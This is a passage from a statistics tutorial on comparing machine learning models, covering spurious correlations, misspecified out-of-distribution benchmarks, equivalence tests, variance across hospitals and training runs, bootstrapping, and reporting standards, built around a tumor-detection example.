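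where the $p_i$ sum to 1 and $b$ sets how quickly a group loses weight as its accuracy moves away from the overall score. Harmony is 1 when all groups have equal weight and approaches 0 when a single group dominates.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed very similar questions, taking the most from benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, often changed significantly, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable. A model's score on PubMedQA therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

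Harmony would not reveal the problem with recipe C, however. $b$ is proportional to the typical distance of the group accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 2 points, so above that minimum, multiplying all the gaps between groups by the same factor leaves Harmony unchanged. With the two stains as groups, A and C both get 0.39, although their gaps are 5 and 20 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend Harmony to describe how performance is distributed, not how large the variation is. Comparing two models still requires the accuracy in each group.

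### Test sets that keep the shortcut useful

A test set can also lack the examples on which two models differ. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of chest images in which many patients with a collapsed lung have a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. The tube is a spurious feature, meaning that its link to the right answer may not hold elsewhere. If images from a new hospital have the same link, a model that detects tubes can score as well as one that detects the collapse itself, and then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

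Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular OOD benchmarks have this defect.

1. A benchmark for robustness to spurious correlations has to penalize models that rely on them.
2. A shift does so only under certain conditions on how it changes those correlations.
3. When the conditions hold, ID and OOD accuracy no longer rise together across models.
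4. On most leading OOD datasets, they do rise together.
5. Most of these datasets are therefore misspecified, meaning that they don't test what researchers use them to test.

In an earlier abstract, for *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen et al. describe a sufficient condition, which is met when the spurious correlation reverses under the shift or its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

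The bird classifier from the discussion of inverse correlations shows why a slight weakening is not enough. Let $r$ be its accuracy when it uses shape, $b$ its accuracy when it uses background, and $s$ the share of photographs on which it uses background. Then

$$\text{ID} = r + s\,(b_{\text{ID}} - r), \qquad \text{OOD} = r + s\,(b_{\text{OOD}} - r)$$

In the earlier example, $r$ was 90 and the shift lowered $b$ from 95 to 50. If the shift lowers $b$ only to 92, OOD accuracy is $90 + 2s$, and the model that relies entirely on the background gets the highest score on both test sets. Relying more on the background lowers OOD accuracy only if $b_{\text{OOD}}$ is below $r$.

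Earlier descriptions of the benchmarks support the premise that many shifts are of the milder kind. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, which introduces new kinds of inputs, from correlation shift, which changes how features relate to labels. It notes that much research had used datasets dominated by diversity shift. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the *WILDS* satellite dataset tests models on images from later years but does not reverse the correlations in the training data. It also says that the datasets in DomainBed, apart from Colored MNIST, were not designed around spurious correlations.

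If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, the finding that no specialized method beat plain training in DomainBed may partly reflect the benchmark's failure to detect real differences. A method that removes shortcuts cannot gain much where the shortcuts still work. But this doesn't fully explain the methods' weak results. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added a spurious feature to medical data and reversed its link to the label in the test environment. When the link was extreme, plain training did worse than chance. The specialized methods did significantly better than plain training only in such extreme cases, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without the added feature.

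A rising line may not mean that the benchmark is misspecified, because the line depends on which models are plotted. Suppose that every bird classifier uses the background half the time and that they differ only in how well they recognize shape, with $r$ between 60 and 90. With $b_{\text{OOD}} = 50$, their accuracies are $\text{ID} = 47.5 + 0.5r$ and $\text{OOD} = 25 + 0.5r$, which form a perfect line with a slope of 1. The shortcut still lowers OOD accuracy considerably, since the best of these models gets 70% OOD but would get 90% if it used shape alone. A line is evidence against a benchmark only if the models differ enough in how much they rely on the shortcut.

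Whether ID and OOD accuracy rise together depends on the training labels as well as on the difference between training and test data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested models on a version of Colored MNIST in which color was less informative in the test data than in training. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The relation was also negative on satellite images with wrong training labels, but it stayed positive when training stopped before the networks had fitted those labels.

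The absence of a line also doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. Stanford HAI relays a recommendation that researchers prefer benchmarks without a line. Camelyon17 would qualify, but part of its scatter may come from having only ten test slides, so choosing benchmarks for their scatter could favor noisy ones. A clear negative slope, or direct evidence that a known shortcut fails on the test data, would be more convincing.

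Out-of-distribution accuracy can also rise with in-distribution accuracy across a whole benchmark even when parts of that benchmark do test for shortcuts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, it found coherent groups of examples on which the trend breaks down. Because the method looks for exceptions, the best way to check that a subset is real is to test it with models that were not used in the search. The result suggests analyzing existing benchmarks in parts before discarding them.

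A benchmark may also be misspecified for one claim and suitable for another. If a hospital expects new scanners but the same link between tubes and collapsed lungs, a test set with new scanners and the old link measures what the hospital needs to know. That test set cannot support the claim that a model ignores the tubes.

### Positive controls

For a positive control, researchers take a model they know to be worse in the relevant way and score it on the same test set. If it doesn't score lower, equal scores for two other models are little evidence that those models are equally good.

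The tumor group could slightly darken every tumor in the training patches and use recipe A to train another model on them. It can confirm that this model relies on darkness by testing it on patches where the healthy tissue is darkened instead. It then tests the model on the ordinary patches from the new hospital. If the model still scores 71%, accuracy on those patches can't distinguish a detector that relies on darkness from one that doesn't. A smaller network would be a poor control because it would probably score lower on any test set, whether or not that set tests for this shortcut.

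The positive control should also produce a failure about as large as the ones that matter. The clinical experiment with the reversed link is a positive control, but a model that falls below chance only shows that the test can detect a very large failure. Dokme and colleagues came closer to a graded control by varying how emotional their rewritten problems were. They used language models to discard rewrites that changed the mathematics. As the emotional intensity rose, the average drop for four small open models grew from 2.8 to 17.5 points. At the setting with the largest drop, 39% of the rewrites had changed the mathematics, so some faulty ones may have passed the filter and exaggerated the effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether the test is equally sensitive for frontier models.

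They also rewrote the problems without emotion to test whether rewording alone changes accuracy. Accuracy changed by about one point on average, in no consistent direction. The open models' average drop on GSM8K was much larger, at 4 to 5 points. GPT-5.4's drop on ARC-Challenge was only about one point, so this test gives little evidence that emotion rather than rewording caused it.

### Equivalence tests

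To support a claim of "no meaningful difference", researchers have to choose a margin $\Delta$ below which a difference would be unimportant, and they should choose it before seeing the results. They can then run an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least $\Delta$ in one direction or the other, whereas the usual test starts from the assumption of no difference. To conclude that any difference is smaller than $\Delta$, they need evidence against a difference that large in either direction.

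The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, of whether the difference is above $-\Delta$ and whether it is below $+\Delta$. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval, 1.645 standard errors to either side of the measured difference, lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

The examples in the table use a margin of 2 points.

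| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.1 | −0.7 to 0.9 | No meaningful difference |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.1 | 0.3 to 1.9 | A real difference, but smaller than the margin |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | −3.0 to 3.2 | −2.5 to 2.7 | Undecided |
| 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 to 8.1 | 2.4 to 7.6 | A real difference, equivalence not supported |

The third row gives the standard error for the two models that scored near 96% on 300 questions each. Even identical scores could not have established that the models were equivalent to within 2 points, because the 90% interval extends 2.6 points to either side. If the models are truly equal, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires a margin of about 2.9 standard errors. For a 2-point margin, that takes roughly 1,650 questions per model, slightly more than detecting a 2-point difference.

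Many comparisons end up undecided, and few papers report this as clearly as *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026). *CÆNL* compares an adaptive rule for setting the strength of a training penalty with a constant strength, over ten seeds. The constant had slightly higher average accuracy, and the paper concludes that the comparisons "establish neither adaptive superiority nor equivalence".

An equivalence test also applies only to the kind of data in the test set. With enough images in which collapsed lungs and chest tubes occur together, a model that relies on the tubes could pass as equivalent, within a margin of half a point, to one that relies on the lungs. Testing a model known to rely on tubes as a positive control would expose the problem, because that model would pass too.

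## Designing a comparison that can tell noise from signal

The research group has trained each recipe once and tested the models on one new hospital, where B leads by 2.5 points. Suppose it starts again, with enough money to train more models and label patches from several hospitals. It must make several decisions before any training, so that the results can't influence them.

### Decisions to make before training

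The group first writes down the claim it wants to support. In its *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (February 2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two language models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The group chooses the claim most readers would take from its paper, that recipe B is more accurate than recipe A on average across hospitals of a stated kind. For this claim, variation from the choice of hospitals, seeds and patches all counts as noise.

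Next, it commits to choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints by accuracy on held-back patches from the training hospitals, and it specifies the number of runs, the statistical test and how it will handle failed runs. If it dropped failed runs after seeing the scores, its claim would apply only to successful runs. Choices like these can decide the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label data. The re-evaluation found that a dishonest researcher could have reversed the sign of 68% of the significant effects through the choice of model and prompt.

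The group then gives both recipes the same number of tuning trials and the same data for choosing among those trials. It also has to decide whether to vary the training data. According to *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024), researchers can treat the data as fixed if everyone who uses the method will train on exactly the same data. If users will train on different data, the comparison could come out differently for them, because one method may be more sensitive to mislabeled examples or outliers. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomizing as many sources of variation as possible.

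Finally, the group tests every run at every hospital, using the same patches for both recipes. Because its claim is about hospitals, the group analyzes one difference per hospital, averaged over runs and patches.

### The variance of the average lead

Suppose the group trains $R$ runs of each recipe and tests them in $G$ environments with $n$ examples each. Let $D_g$ be B's true lead in environment $g$, averaged over all possible runs, and $\bar D$ its average over all environments of this kind. As before, a run's true accuracy differs from its recipe's average by $t$, its advantage everywhere, plus $u_g$, its extra advantage in environment $g$. The error in the measured average lead $\hat D$ is then

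$$\hat D - \bar D = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g (D_g - \bar D) + (\bar t_B - \bar t_A) + \frac{1}{G}\sum_g (\bar u_{B,g} - \bar u_{A,g}) + \frac{1}{G}\sum_g e_g$$

where $\bar t$ and $\bar u$ are averages over the $R$ runs of a recipe, and $e_g$ is the sampling error in environment $g$. If the environments and runs are independent draws, the four parts are uncorrelated and their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{T}{G} + \frac{2S}{R} + \frac{2I}{RG} + \frac{E}{G}$$

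$T$ is the variance of the true lead between environments, earlier written $\tau^2$. $S$ is the variance of $t$ between runs, and $I$ is the variance of $u_g$, the run-by-environment interaction. Both include a factor of 2 because each recipe contributes its own runs. $E$ is the paired sampling variance in one environment with $n$ examples, corrected for clustering. Messing uses the same rule for language-model evaluations, dividing each variance component by the number of items, prompts or judges that the researchers average over.

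In the hospital example, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.0 points between runs, so $S + I = 9$. The group assumes $S = 1$ and $I = 8$ because, in Jordan's ImageNet experiment, most of a run's advantage did not carry over to other test sets. The clustered standard error of 2.1 points for 1,000 patches from 20 slides gives $E = 4.29$. This figure comes from a single pair of runs and is slightly too high for averages over many runs. $T = 4$ means B's true lead has a standard deviation of 2 points between hospitals. This value is a guess, since variation between hospitals can't be estimated from the first hospital alone.

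The formula also shows why the group should test every run at every hospital. With 12 runs per recipe, each tested at all four hospitals, the runs contribute $2/12 + 16/48 = 0.5$ to the variance. If the group instead tested each run at only one hospital, with three runs of each recipe per hospital, the contribution would be $2 \times 9/12 = 1.5$.

### More hospitals or more runs

| Hospitals | Runs per recipe | $T/G$ | $2S/R$ | $2I/(RG)$ | $E/G$ | Standard error |
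|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 16.00 | 4.29 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.07 | 1.5 points |
| 12 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 1.0 point |
| 12 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.36 | 2.0 points |

With four hospitals and ten runs per recipe, training 180 more models would reduce the standard error from 1.6 to 1.5 points, while adding eight hospitals would reduce it to 1.0. More hospitals shrink every term except $2S/R$, but more runs shrink only the two terms that come from seeds.

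Doubling either number halves the interaction term, so the comparison depends on the other terms. Doubling the environments helps more when

$$\frac{T+E}{G} > \frac{2S}{R}$$

With four hospitals and ten runs, the left side is 2.07 and the right side is 0.20. With 12 hospitals and one run, they are 0.69 and 2.00, so the group should train more runs first. More runs are also the better choice when seeds have a large effect that is the same at every hospital. If $S$ were 9 and $I$ were 0, the $2S/R$ term would add 1.8 to the variance with ten runs at four hospitals, almost as much as the hospitals and patches together.

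The group can add hospitals without adding labels. The four hospitals provide 20 slides each, or 80 in total. If the group instead takes ten slides from each of eight hospitals, $E/G$ stays at 1.07, but $T/G$ and the interaction term are halved. The standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.4 points with the same number of patches.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues measured how reliably benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. For rankings meant to hold across different kinds of tasks, they project a reliability of 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with the same number of tasks spread over nine benchmarks.

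The analysis also separated the effect of the model from that of its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from testing few scaffolds. Most of the nine main benchmarks had only two scaffolds and none had more than three, so estimates of how much scaffolds matter are also uncertain.

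A pilot study can show which component of the variance is largest, and Messing recommends a small one that varies every factor likely to matter. In his study of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most. In a safety benchmark where language models judged the answers, the choice of judge contributed the most variance.

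However, pilots with few environments give very rough estimates. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks to estimate the reliability of a model ranking, and got 0.25 on the same kind of scale, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88. So the group should check whether its plan would still work if $T$ were several times larger than assumed.

### A t-test for few environments

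In the real study, the group has to estimate the variances from the data. It calculates B's lead $\hat D_g$ at each hospital, averaged over runs, and takes the standard deviation $s$ of these leads. The squared standard error $s^2/G$ estimates three of the four terms together, because variation between hospitals, the interaction and sampling error all make the measured leads differ from one hospital to the next.

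With four hospitals, $s$ is very imprecise and will often be too small by chance. An interval extending 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the observed average would then contain the true average lead only about 86% of the time, even if the leads are normally distributed. The larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution corrects for this. It depends on $G-1$, the degrees of freedom, and is 12.7 for two environments, 3.18 for four and 2.20 for twelve.

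The simple t-test leaves out $2S/R$ because runs that are better everywhere raise the lead equally at all hospitals. To include this term, the group can average each run's accuracy over all hospitals, calculate the variance of these averages within each recipe, and divide the sum of the two variances by $R$. Adding the result to $s^2/G$ counts the interaction twice, so the total is slightly too large. A mixed model can estimate all the terms together, but it also needs more than a few environments.

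Suppose B's average lead is again 2.5 points and the estimated variances equal the assumed ones. With four hospitals and ten runs, the 95% interval is 2.5 ± 5.2, or −2.7 to 7.7 points, which is too wide to show whether B is better. With 100 runs, the interval is still −2.1 to 7.1 points.

With 12 hospitals and ten runs, the interval for B's lead is 0.3 to 4.7 points (p = 0.03), which supports the claim that B is better on average across hospitals of this kind. The group was somewhat lucky to reach significance, because this design would detect a true lead of 2.5 points only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 20 hospitals.

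Although B leads on average, recipe A is better at about one hospital in ten if the true values are the ones assumed. A hospital that trains only one model may also get an unlucky seed. The lead of one run of B over one run of A at a random hospital has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 + 2 + 16} = 4.7$ points, so B's run would be better 70% of the time. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* proposes using this kind of probability as a criterion for improvement, with a threshold of 75%. That threshold separated real improvements from noise well in the paper's five case studies. B would narrowly miss it despite a significant average lead.

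### A recipe against itself, and other controls

Comparing a training recipe with itself under new random seeds shows how often an analysis finds differences that do not exist. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, did this for seven tasks in which a network labels words in a text, such as the names of people and places. For each task, they trained 100,000 networks from one recipe, split them randomly into two groups, and compared pairs of networks on the standard test set.

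Reimers and Gurevych compared pairs of networks trained with identical recipes. A significance test with a 5% threshold should give a significant result for about 5% of such pairs, but it did so for 10.7% to 34.5%, depending on the task. The test was sound, because the two networks in a pair often did differ in true accuracy despite sharing a recipe. Even when the researchers compared the best of 50 networks from each group, chosen by validation score, the rate was 9.4% to 29.1%.

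The rate depends on how much true accuracy varies between runs. Jordan (2023) found almost no such variation for long training on CIFAR-10, so the rate there should be close to 5%. In the hospital example it would be about 39%, if the paired standard error between two runs of A is 2.1 points, the same as between A and B.

The group can apply the same control to its full analysis by training two sets of ten runs from recipe A and comparing them at all 12 hospitals. A t-test that left out $2S/R$ would find a significant difference about 9% of the time instead of 5%, but the group would have to repeat the control many times to detect the excess. The control can't check the variation between hospitals, because a recipe's true lead over itself is zero at every hospital.

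As a second control, the group scores the same models on new slides from the same hospital. If B's lead disappears, it probably depended on the first set of slides, or on choices the group made after seeing those results. If the lead remains, it may still come from lucky seeds or an unusual hospital, because the seeds and the hospital are the same as before. The second sample must also be large enough to show whether the lead has changed. With 20 slides in each sample, the difference between the two measured leads has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a fall from 2.5 points to 0.5 could easily be noise.

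| Control | Alternative explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Recipe A against itself with new seeds | Luck with seeds can pass for a difference between recipes |
| Same models, new slides from the same hospital | The lead depends on the particular slides |
| Unchanged recipes, hospital not used before | The lead depends on the hospitals used in development |
| Effective robustness | B is better on all data, including familiar data |
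| Model trained on the new hospital | Harder patches cause the drop in accuracy |
| Positive control | The test cannot register the relevant difference |

### Resampling environments, runs and examples

A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty without a separate formula for each term. Each repetition draws $G$ hospitals with replacement from the $G$ tested, and $R$ runs with replacement from each recipe. It uses the same drawn runs at all hospitals, because a run that does well at one may do well at others. It can also draw slides with replacement within each hospital, keeping each slide's patches together and using the same slides for both recipes. It then calculates B's average lead. The spread of these leads over several thousand repetitions gives the standard error and the interval.

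Which of the three to draw depends on the claim.

| Claim about | Hospitals | Runs | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| These two models at these hospitals | Fixed | Fixed | Resampled |
| These recipes at these hospitals | Fixed | Resampled | Resampled |
| These recipes at hospitals of this kind | Resampled | Resampled | Kept with their hospital |

In the last row, resampling whole hospitals already accounts for sampling error, because that error is part of the differences between the hospitals' measured leads. Resampling slides as well would count it twice. With 12 hospitals and ten runs, the bootstrap standard error would be about 1.1 points without resampling slides and 1.2 with it, compared with a true value of 1.0.

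Leaving out a source of variation can make a result look much stronger. Sellam and colleagues showed this in 2021 with the "Multi-Bootstrap", which resamples both training runs and test examples. They compared two ways of using text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns to reduce gender bias in BERT. One method trained BERT on this text from scratch, and the other continued training existing models on it. They trained 25 runs for each method and measured how closely the models' errors followed real gender differences in 60 occupations.

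Training from scratch gave the lower bias score, by 0.064. When Sellam and colleagues resampled only the runs, the p-value was 0.005, so someone who treated the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest would have reported a clear improvement. The p-value was 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when they resampled both.

No bootstrap can be exact for crossed data, where every run is evaluated in every environment. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites McCullagh, who proved this and found that resampling rows and columns independently slightly overestimates the variance. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that this independent resampling also works reasonably well when the data are very unbalanced.

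The overestimate arises because the bootstrap counts the interaction about three times. The number of times a particular run at a particular hospital appears in a repetition is the product of two random counts. Each count has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so its average square is about 2, and the variance of the product is about $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$.

With few environments, the bootstrap can also err in the opposite direction and give intervals that are too narrow. Resampling four hospitals can produce only 35 different combinations, and on average the bootstrap underestimates the variance between hospitals by a quarter. It also lacks the larger multiplier that the t-distribution applies to small samples. The t-test is safer here, although it assumes that the leads are roughly normally distributed, which nobody can check with four values.

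### How much evidence a single run needs

Many papers compare one run of each method. In medical imaging, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers had more than a 5% chance of naming the wrong method as the better one. Their model accounted only for error from the limited number of test cases. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) extended it to simulate how seeds affect claims that one method is better.

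Sanchez and colleagues added the variance between runs. If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between runs of the two methods, the standard error becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{AB}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2}$$

They set both to 1 point, near the middle of published values between 0.2 and 2.4. In segmentation, a model outlines an organ or tumor, and the Dice score measures how much that outline overlaps the correct one. The table shows the lead in Dice that their formula requires to keep the chance of a wrong claim below 5%, given their typical values for the variation between cases and the correlation between methods.

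| Test cases | Lead required, ignoring seeds | Lead required, with seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.3 points |

A one-point lead would be unreliable even with unlimited test cases, because there would still be a 24% chance that the other method is better. For classification, Sanchez and colleagues report that with fewer than 300 test cases, the chance of a wrong claim can exceed 5% even when the lead is 6 points.

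These thresholds may be too high for some tasks. The published values of $\delta$ come from test sets with 16 to 188 cases, so part of their spread probably comes from independent changes on individual cases, which $\text{SE}_{AB}$ already includes. Jordan's estimator would remove that part. Sanchez and colleagues also expect less variation on larger test sets and call for an experiment to test the simulation.

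Under a shift, however, a one-point threshold may be too low. With the 3-point spread in the hospital example, a lead would need to be at least 7.0 points even with unlimited patches. These thresholds apply only to single runs. Averaging ten runs of each method divides the variance this spread adds by ten.

### When only one trained model exists

Developers usually train only one final version of each of the largest language models, and outsiders can't train another. A comparison of these models can therefore support a claim about the finished models, but not about the methods that produced them.

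For two finished models, an advantage that holds everywhere belongs to the quantity of interest, so $S$ drops out of the noise. But the interaction remains, because each model still suits some environments better than others. Across $G$ environments, the variance of the average lead is

$$\frac{T + 2I + E}{G}$$

With the hospital figures, the standard error falls from 2.5 points with four hospitals to 1.4 with twelve. If each recipe has been run only once, that is therefore a reason to test in more environments. These can be datasets from different sources for a language model, or different scaffolds for an agent.

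Benchmark data can support a claim about a model with its scaffold better than a claim about the model alone. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the underlying models with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. A company that will use the tested combination can therefore rely on the ranking more than a company that plans to put the same model in its own software.

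Averaging repeated answers reduces prediction noise here too, as does averaging over intermediate checkpoints when they are available. When Wang compared two training runs on 500 software repair tasks, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 when averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging over checkpoints makes the comparison of these two runs more precise, but it can't replace training with new seeds because all the checkpoints of a run share its training history.

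To test a method rather than a finished model, researchers can apply it to several existing models and compare each one before and after. Sellam and colleagues did this when they continued training their 25 BERT runs. The original runs had bias scores from about 0.1 to 0.7, so comparing one changed run with a different original run could have shown either an increase or a decrease in bias. Comparing each run with its own starting point showed an average reduction of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

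If the older method has only one model but the new method can be rerun, Sellam and colleagues recommend training several runs of the new method and reporting where the older model's score falls among theirs. If the older model scores below all the new runs, that is some evidence that the new method is better, but the older model could have been an unlucky run.

### What to report

Such reports have no settled standard. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its early 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

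A paper should state its claim in one sentence that includes the kind of environments the claim covers and how the researchers chose them. It should give the selection rule, the tuning budget of each recipe, the number of variants tried and any change from the original plan. For sample size, it should list how many environments, runs and groups of similar examples there were, as well as how many examples.

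The results should include both recipes' ID accuracy, the scores of every run in every environment, and the average lead with its interval. Readers also need to know which sources of variation the interval covers and how small a difference the design could have detected. If the researchers publish which examples each run got right, and label the slide or template each example came from, other people can redo the analysis for a different claim.

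The main result in the hospital example could read, "Across 12 hospitals, with ten runs per recipe, B was 2.5 points more accurate than A (95% interval 0.3 to 4.7, allowing for the choice of hospitals, seeds and slides). The estimated standard deviation of B's true lead across hospitals was 2 points."
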